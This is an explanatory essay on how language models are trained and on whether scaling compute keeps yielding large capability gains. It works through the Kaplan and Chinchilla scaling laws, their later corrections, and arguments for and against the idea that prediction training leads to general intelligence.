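# Will scaling deep learning keep producing large capability gains, and is training on prediction loss a limited route to intelligence?

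## How language models are trained and what scaling means

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network makes predictions about existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions more accurate. Scaling means training with more parameters, more text and more compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes (counted in FLOP).

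Language models learn to predict text through a procedure simple enough to follow by hand, but researchers disagree about how far scaling it can go. Some doubt that the gains in capability will stay large as each improvement in prediction takes more resources. Others doubt that a system can reach general intelligence by learning to predict text, however far it is scaled.

### One training step

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in "She drank a cup of tea" is one token, the network receives "She drank" and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The true next token is "a", and the network's score at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "a". The score is zero if that probability was 1 and larger the closer it was to 0. Each later position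 is scored the same way, and the network always receives the true preceding text rather than its own predictions.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability it received | Minus the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drank | a | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| She drank a | cup | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| She drank a cup | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| She drank a cup of | tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average of the last column, 1.15, is the loss on this fragment. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 3.2. The network's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens each time.

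For each parameter, calculus then gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. Gradient descent moves all the parameters slightly in those directions at once. Suppose this step raises the probability of "cup" from 0.10 to 0.12 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. The loss falls to 1.11 and the perplexity to 3.0, without anyone having written a rule about cups. The next fragment will move the same parameters in a slightly different direction.

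Real training steps average over far more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), most steps covered 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about half a million predictions, and a standard run took 250,000 steps. To see what a network has learned beyond memorising, researchers measure its loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of training. This is called the pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

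### The stages of training

Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, which keeps the same loss and changes only the data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole attempt at a task, and a grader scores it because there is no true next token to compare with. Training then makes attempts with a high score, or reward, more likely. For some tasks, the grader can be an ordinary program that tests the model's code or checks its final answer.

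Pretraining and fine-tuning minimise loss on data, while reinforcement learning maximises reward. All three use gradient descent to adjust the model. Critics' objections to gradient descent itself therefore apply to every stage, but objections to imitating human text are much weaker against a model that has also learned from its own graded attempts.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it. People dispute the claim about post-training, since reinforcement learning may also add abilities that the base model never had.

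### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design that most language models use, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. (They left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers.) The exact shape of the network hardly mattered. Its size did, and so did the amount of data, each following a power law as long as the other was plentiful:

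L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for a dataset of D tokens

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters here multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The corresponding exponent for compute was 0.050, so small that large reductions in loss require very large increases in compute.

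Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that these formulas wrongly let the loss fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so the curves must level off somewhere. The group guessed at a floor of about 1.7 per token, based on the point where two of their trends crossed, but warned that the location of this point was very uncertain.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

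L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

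The two papers differ on how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a larger model has to be trained on less data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and the Hoffmann formula is now named after it.

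However, the numbers Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a member of the original team later confirmed, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The refitted formula implies about 20 training tokens per parameter. The published one implied about 70, which conflicted with the original paper's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

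| Symbol | What it stands for | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | size of the penalty for few parameters | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | size of the penalty for little data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Putting the two models into the refitted formula shows what went wrong with Gopher. Its penalty for size comes to 0.050 and its penalty for data to 0.132, for a total loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly even, 0.081 and 0.075, and its total is 1.97. In perplexity that is a move from 7.4 to 7.2, with the floor at 6.2. It looks like very little. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. (Some of that may come from elsewhere, since Chinchilla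 also used a better version of the optimiser, the program that carries out gradient descent.)

### What later work changed

The exact numbers in both laws are now out of date. The constants depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a formula from 2022 should not be used to predict the loss of a 2026 model. The main finding, that size and data should grow together, has held up under a good deal of checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, and that correcting them left the ratio of training tokens to parameters at about 20.

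Researchers also explained why Kaplan's scaling law differed from Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the learning rate, the size of each gradient step, because Kaplan's group had not lowered it on a schedule that matched the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and correcting one factor at a time. They measured how the exponent relating the best model size to compute changed with each correction. On one of their datasets, it started at 0.84. Counting the compute of the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size then gave 0.50,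 Chinchilla's value, even without the matched schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived an exponent close to Kaplan's from Chinchilla's own formula by leaving out the embedding parameters and simulating only small models.

Scaling did not suddenly begin to work better in 2022, even though the exponent is 0.076 in Kaplan's law and 0.34 in Chinchilla's. Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that can never fall (E), while Chinchilla's describes only the reducible part. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) showed that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

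Although E is called "irreducible", it is a fitted number that depends on the particular text and set-up. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the formula to two-layer networks that saw only 100 tokens at a time, E came out at 2.80. Nobody has measured the true unpredictability of English this way, so a claim that models are "close to the floor" depends heavily on which fitted value of E is used.

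Researchers have also questioned the formula's shape. It adds the two penalties as if they were independent, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that growing model and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms allow. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power, which is one extra fitted parameter. This cut the error in forecasting their own largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another group's runs the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a term for repeated text. This term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data, and past some point another pass over the same text increases the loss.

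The most serious problem for forecasting is that very different curves can fit the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would take. Some of that spread comes from sloppy fitting, but even on artificial data, they found a 75-fold difference between two fits within 1% of the best possible. Scaling laws are good evidence that more compute will lower the loss, but much weaker evidence of how much compute a particular loss will take far beyond the runs used to fit them.

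### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling will continue" can mean at least three things. It can mean that pretraining loss will keep falling as developers spend more. It can mean that capability will keep rising, so that new models do things older ones could not. Or it can mean that training on prediction alone is enough to reach general intelligence.

None of these guarantees the next. Loss could keep falling without capability improving, if most of what remains to be predicted is trivia. Reinforcement learning could also raise capability while pretraining loss stays flat. And loss and capability could both keep improving for years in systems that need much more than prediction. In 2026, OpenAI published a chart of falling log-perplexity. Raschka took it as support for the view that pretraining has not plateaued, but noted that it measures next-token prediction, not success at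 tasks.

A smooth loss curve does not prove that intelligence is growing. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in small transformers trained to predict a random walk on a random network of about 8,000 points, where the only thing to learn is which points are connected. A smooth curve may also hide large changes. Kaplan and colleagues compared the steady improvement in loss to economic growth, where the total does not show the particular inventions behind it, and they left open whether lower loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about. The essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* disputes the claim that prediction is enough. It attributes the problem to self-supervised learning, in which the text supplies its own right answers, so on its view adjusting the training recipe would not help.

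The dispute is usually about "dramatic" gains, which here means that a model can do a new kind of task, such as helping to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for years. A few more points on an exam, like Chinchilla's seven on MMLU, do not count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports gains of both sorts, with a 98% score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and contributions to solving long-open problems in mathematics. These results are good evidence that capability was still rising in 2026. But OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), so the results do not show how far prediction alone would have got.

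## The case that scaling will keep producing large gains

People who expect scaling to keep producing large gains usually combine three claims. First, a model can predict text well only by capturing what produced it, including human knowledge and reasoning. Second, simple methods that can use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on expert insight. Third, as compute grew by many orders of magnitude, larger models kept predicting better and gained abilities that nobody had programmed. If all this holds, more scaling should bring more abilities.

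### Why prediction might require understanding

Developers train a model to predict text, but they want it to translate, answer questions or write code. In a 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked why getting better at prediction should help with those tasks. He answered that prediction is a form of compression (transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*).

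Any predictor can double as a file compressor. A suitable code spends about −log₂(p) bits on a token to which the model gave probability p, so well-predicted tokens take little space. In "She drank a cup of tea", the word "of" had a probability of 0.80 and costs 0.3 bits, while "cup" had 0.10 and costs 3.3. The four predicted words take 6.6 bits together. This is the training loss again, added up instead of averaged and measured in bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. (Whoever unpacks the file also needs the model, so a full count includes the model's own size.)

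Now suppose X is a huge collection of ordinary text and Y is a set of chemistry questions with answers. A good compressor C should need no more space for the two together than for each alone:

length of C(X + Y) ≤ length of C(X) + length of C(Y)

Compressing X and Y together gives a shorter result only because of structure they share. If a textbook in X explains why salts dissolve, the compressor can use that explanation to shorten the answers in Y, even if nothing marks the textbook as relevant. Pretraining does this joint compression because the loss on a combined dataset is the sum of the losses on its parts.

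The best possible compressor would find the shortest computer program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K. It can never be much worse than any other method:

K(X) ≤ length of C(X) + length of the program for C + a small constant

The reason is that "run C's unpacking program on C's output" is a program that produces X. No computer can calculate K in general. But a neural network is a kind of small program, and gradient descent searches among such programs by adjusting parameters. Sutskever suggested that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor and so learn more of what can be learned from the data.

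As evidence from outside language, Sutskever described a 2020 experiment in which OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next pixel in unlabelled images, then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the network's internal activity. Models that predicted pixels better also allowed more accurate recognition, up to 99% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. On the harder ImageNet set, they fell somewhat short of the best methods at the time.

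In theory, an ideal compressor would use whatever in X helps with Y, but X may contain nothing that helps. Sutskever pointed out that training on random noise, for example, teaches nothing. The theory also doesn't measure how close gradient descent gets to the ideal, and Sutskever admitted that the link still needed a lot of hand-waving.

In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic raises another objection by arguing that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that adding the finished theory to Einstein does not make a more intelligent system. In a language model, gradient descent did the compressing, so the model's knowledge does not prove that the model could discover anything. This is a good reason not to define intelligence as low loss. The objection is weaker against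 models that can learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, because there the finished model does some of the learning itself.

### A task with no human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training a model to predict human writing does not limit it to the writers' abilities, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone who picked 53 and 61 only had to multiply them to write 3,233, but a model that sees 3,233 has to factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring their product is close to impossible.

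More ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to guess beforehand. A writer can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict immediately. Anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which one a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

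Yudkowsky then called it "naked mathematical truth" that this task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that being a human has no ceiling either, since a cleverer person would do better at most of the things people try to do. They accepted a narrower claim, that training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level. This means the training objective doesn't impose a ceiling at human level, but a network may still never learn to make the improvements it rewards. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT models would not factor large numbers. A model could fail on every page that requires such factoring and still have an excellent average loss, because those pages are so rare.

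### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The claim about general methods comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) found the same pattern in one field after another over 70 years. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and a cruder method that used far more compute overtook their program.

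In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used expert knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it eventually outperform the others.

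Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" only partly supports language models. They fit the lesson in that nobody programmed grammar or facts into them. But Sutton named search and learning in general as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he wanted AI that can discover things as people do, rather than AI that contains what people have discovered. A text corpus is full of human discoveries. Someone could accept the whole essay and still expect a different kind of learning to overtake text prediction.

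*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), based a forecast on the historical pattern. According to its "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must first invent the parts of a mind one by one. The strong hypothesis does not claim that text is enough. Gwern called GPT-3 a big part of the picture but not all, and imagined a successor that also learned from video and served as the core of a planning agent trained by reinforcement learning.

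Arithmetic shows why a new ability might be the "easiest" solution. At first, a network can lower its loss by memorising sums, which takes less capacity than learning a general method of addition. But the internet contains too many different sums to memorise, so as training continues the memorised list has to grow and still fails on new cases. At some point, the general method takes less capacity than the list would need to predict them all. Gwern expected the switch from one to the other to be abrupt, and to happen only if the model is large enough and the data varied enough to rule out shortcuts.

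GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, looked like a case of this. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and it could learn tasks such as unscrambling anagrams just from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and its loss stayed on the trend of smaller models. By 2023, Patel's Believer could point to steady improvement over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and to OpenAI's success in forecasting GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute.

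These abilities may not have been entirely new. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, noted that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks after fine-tuning. Some of GPT-3's apparent gain may have come from better identifying the task from the prompt, in which case scale had made existing abilities easier to bring out.

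### Why a small fall in loss may matter

If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 per token, the probability it assigns to the average token rises by a factor of only about 1.1. But the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the gain compounds. Over 100 tokens, the log-probability rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10, which makes the passage e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the new model as under the old one.

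That number depends on the length of the passage (for 10 tokens it is only 2.7), and it does not show where the improvement came from. Perhaps every token became about 10% more likely, say from 0.50 to 0.55, because the model predicts phrasing slightly better. Or perhaps 95 tokens kept the same probability and five rose from 0.10 to 0.74, because they gave the result of a calculation the model can now do. The loss falls by 0.1 in both cases, so a small average gain can come from a large change in ability, but the arithmetic does not show that it did.

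Believers expect the more interesting kind of change because of the order in which models learn. Gwern described the stages with rough figures, in bits per character:

| What the model has learned | Loss, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 |
| How common each letter and space is | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
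| Word order, so that sentences begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| A person doing the same task | about 0.7 |

The early, easy stages remove most of the loss, and later ones remove very little. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun compared with a model that knows the answer. That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that fixing the errors that remain longest takes causal reasoning, common sense or insight into other people.

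*Dmitry's Koan* (2025) makes a similar point about trained networks. Simple statistics on which tokens tend to follow the previous two or three account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a state-of-the-art one with 80 billion parameters. Nearly everything that makes the large model useful must then correspond to the small remaining reduction in loss.

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73 in natural-log units. Gwern reckoned that it had halved because he compared GPT-3's figure with a GPT-2 loss of 3.3, which is in bits. If anything, the correction strengthens the case for scaling, since a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same jump in ability.

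But some of the remaining loss comes from trivia, and one of Gwern's own reasons for doubt was that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

### Abilities waiting in a good predictor

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an updated version of the case in November 2026. In his simplified account, developers build a large computer, use it to train a compressor on a huge amount of data, and then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities already latent in it. For example, GPT-4 could make good use of chains of thought, working through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI noticed this and trained later models to do it well, which led to its reasoning models. Pachocki links each of these abilities to a level of pretraining loss, and expects that as loss nears its minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in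 intelligence.

Like Raschka's account of post-training, this is open to the objection that later training may also add abilities, in which case pretraining loss matters less. Pachocki conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity at all. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) made the more limited claim that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) questioned whether lower loss had caused OpenAI's recent jump in mathematics, since so much else was improving at the same time.

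### "It only predicts the next token"

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to critics who think the case fails because a language model is only a next-token predictor. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about neither. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to predict better. If so, people are products of prediction training too, which would mean that such training does not rule out thinking.

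Alexander cites a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts whether the next token will be a line break. To do this, the model has to keep count of the characters already on the line. It represents this count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected line length by rotating such curves. Gradient descent produced this method, without anyone designing it, because it lowered the loss.

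So we can't tell what a model can do just from knowing that it learned by predicting tokens. This is a problem for people who are optimistic about scaling as well as for skeptics. A model may have a real procedure for counting characters and a shallow trick for another task, and we can only find out which it uses by looking inside it or testing it.

### Where the argument is weakest

Doing a task perfectly can require much more intelligence than doing it fairly well. A perfect predictor of detective stories would have to solve the crime, while a decent one might only need to know that the first suspect is usually innocent. Gwern took this objection seriously and compared the reasoning of believers in text prediction to a magic trick. Theorists already have "universal" methods that would solve every problem on an impossibly large computer, and text prediction could have turned out to be just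 as impractical. GPT-3 persuaded him because it showed gains at a cost that a company could afford.

According to nost, the argument was missing an account of how quickly ability grows with compute. He accepted that loss would keep falling and might approach the floor, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. But if a noticeably smarter model takes 100 more orders of magnitude of compute instead of one, none of this matters in practice. The abilities people care about might all lie in a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Gwern's point about the last bits would then count against him, because the deepest gains could also require more compute than anyone can afford.

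In 2021 nost predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The mathematics that models did in 2026 shows that this forecast was wrong. But those models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their ability can't be attributed entirely to prediction training.

The argument is also weak where it infers future gains from the past trend. Patel's Believer replies that engineers built steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics, and that chipmakers have kept Moore's law going despite repeated predictions that it would end. Patel himself noted that fusion power and flying cars also looked possible in theory. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level general AI by 2040.

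Theorists have since partly explained the trend in loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data from two properties of the text alone. These are how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them (exponent β) and how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the context gets longer (exponent γ). The predicted scaling exponent is γ/(2β), and it matches the measured curves closely, especially for models that use long contexts. There is no comparable theory for capability. When Pachocki published his list of abilities and loss levels, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

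Developers have also changed what they scale. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord describes how developers scaled up pretraining more slowly after GPT-4 and turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which dramatically improved reasoning. People who expect scaling to keep working can fairly answer that Moore's law also lasted because engineers kept changing their methods. But their forecast then depends on researchers continuing to find new things to scale, which a formula for pretraining loss cannot guarantee.

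## The case that each further gain costs too much

Critics of scaling can accept all the curves that its supporters rely on and still object to the cost. Under a power law with a small exponent, each further cut in loss multiplies the compute needed. Even if the trend holds, the next gain may cost more than any company or government will pay.

### The arithmetic of a small exponent

Suppose loss is proportional to C^−a, where C is compute and a is a positive constant. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−a, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute.

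| Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times |
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,048,576 times |

The first row describes Monte Carlo simulation, in which scientists estimate a quantity by random sampling. They already consider it slow. The last row is the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for training compute. (Their exponents for parameters and data are closer to the middle row.)

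In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published charts make scaling look better than it is. Both axes are logarithmic, but the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude while the loss axis covers about half of one. On Kaplan's chart for compute, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a million-fold. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind.

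Ord saw a similar pattern in finished models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. People noticed the improvement, but in most areas of life they would expect a noticeable improvement after spending 70 times as much. On AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute. Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error once with a million times the compute, and that if they managed it again, a third halving would probably be out of reach.

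Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with the numerical methods that physicists use. Monte Carlo error has a scaling exponent of 0.5, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times the compute. The same cut takes ten billion times the compute with an exponent of 0.1, and 10^20 times with 0.05. They conclude that no reasonable amount of scaling will make language models reliable enough for science. They do not predict a "wall" in the strict sense, where more resources make the results worse, but they think that debate hardly matters because the exponents are already small enough to make the required compute impractical.

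This comparison treats the loss as an error rate, which is a different quantity. Coveney and Succi themselves call the loss a "pseudo-metric", because a slightly wrong guess about the next word often does no harm and a loss of zero isn't the goal. A scientist who needs a tenth as many wrong answers doesn't need a tenth of the loss. Cutting a loss of 2.0 that far would give 0.2, which is far below every floor that researchers have fitted, so no amount of compute would achieve it.

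### What subtracting the floor changes

The million-fold figure also leaves out the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. If developers split their compute C optimally between model size and data, the formula's penalties for limited size and limited data both shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where a and b are the exponents for size and data. That gives a compute exponent of 0.154 with the values Hoffmann and colleagues published and 0.178 with the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues.

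| Assumed floor | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the loss above the floor | Compute to go from 2.0 to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan) | 0.050 | 1,048,576 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.69 (Hoffmann) | 0.154 | 91 times | 13 times |
| 1.82 (Besiroglu) | 0.178 | 49 times | 94 times |

The groups used different models and text, so the rows compare assumptions rather than real training runs. Subtracting a floor from the loss means that halving the remainder takes far less compute, because there is less to halve. But a given small reduction in loss takes more compute. With a floor of 1.82, a model at 2.0 has only 0.18 left to lose, and going down to 1.9 removes more than half of that. Switching from one published fit to the other changes the compute needed for this step by a factor of about seven.

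Ord noticed that Chinchilla's curve for compute bends on a logarithmic chart, and took this as a sign of even worse scaling than Kaplan's. But any curve with a floor bends this way, even if the loss above the floor follows a perfect power law, so the bend doesn't show that learning has become less efficient.

In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) replied to critics who had pointed to the floor under the loss. They call this floor a "pedestal" and accept that the loss above it may fall with an exponent of about 1/3 as models or datasets grow. But they argue that the pedestal soon dominates, so the exponent that matters at large scale is the "running" one, the slope of the total loss at the current size. This equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. For Chinchilla that share is about 8%, so the running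 exponent for compute is 0.178 × 0.08, or about 0.014. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss by less than 3%.

The calculation is correct, but it may not count against scaling. If the floor is the unpredictability of text, the slope is shallow because little remains to be learned, and even the most efficient possible learner would do no better. The low running exponent is a problem only if better methods could learn some of what the fitted floor treats as noise. A milder version of the complaint still holds after the correction, because each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and three halvings take about 115,000 times.

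### Why returns might diminish

Succi and colleagues favour a geometrical explanation of the small exponents from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function by dividing its domain into small cubes and fitting a flat piece in each. Halving the width of the cubes cuts the squared error to a sixteenth, but in d dimensions it multiplies the number of cubes by 2^d. The exponent is therefore 4/d, and halving the squared error takes 2^(d/4) times as many pieces.

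Here d is the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where most of the data lies. At d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources. Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for chatbots, which would mean an exponent of 0.04. They call it remarkable that networks can reduce several thousand dimensions to so few, but think 100 is still too many. A jagged function would lower the exponent further. Their example is turbulence in fluids, which they offer only as an analogy, so it does not show how jagged the function to be learned is for language.

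The cause may instead be that some skills are useful more often than others. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns separate skills roughly in order of how often they help it predict. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². The tenth skill then lowers the average loss by a hundredth as much as the first, even if it helps just as much each time it is used. Once the network has learned n skills, the ones it lacks add a loss roughly proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/k^1.1, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/n^0.1, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many skills.

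On this account, the loss would not show whether the rare skill a model had just learned was finding the flaw in a proof or recalling the results of a minor football league.

Conflict between training examples could slow progress too. A gradient step that makes "tea" more likely after "a cup of" lowers the loss on passages where the next word is "tea" and raises it where the next word is "coffee". Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much such effects cancel out. They trained transformers with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. Within about 6,000 steps, each model's loss curve, plotted on logarithmic axes, bent from a steep line to a much flatter one. They called this bend "loss deceleration" and also found it in two larger open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B.

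| Model | Loss at the bend | Exponent after the bend | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

The exponent here relates loss to the number of training steps. Larger models reached a lower loss before the bend and improved faster after it. Most of their advantage at the bend had appeared by step 32, when training had barely started.

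To measure the conflict, the researchers compared the net change in loss with the total movement:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes

If the loss on one token falls by 0.6 and the loss on another rises by 0.4, the net improvement is 0.2 out of a total movement of 1.0, so D, the share that cancels out, is 0.8. Around the bend in the loss curve, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The share left as net improvement therefore fell tenfold, from 50% to 5%, while the average size of the changes shrank only by a factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this "zero-sum learning", since improving the loss on some tokens makes it worse on others.

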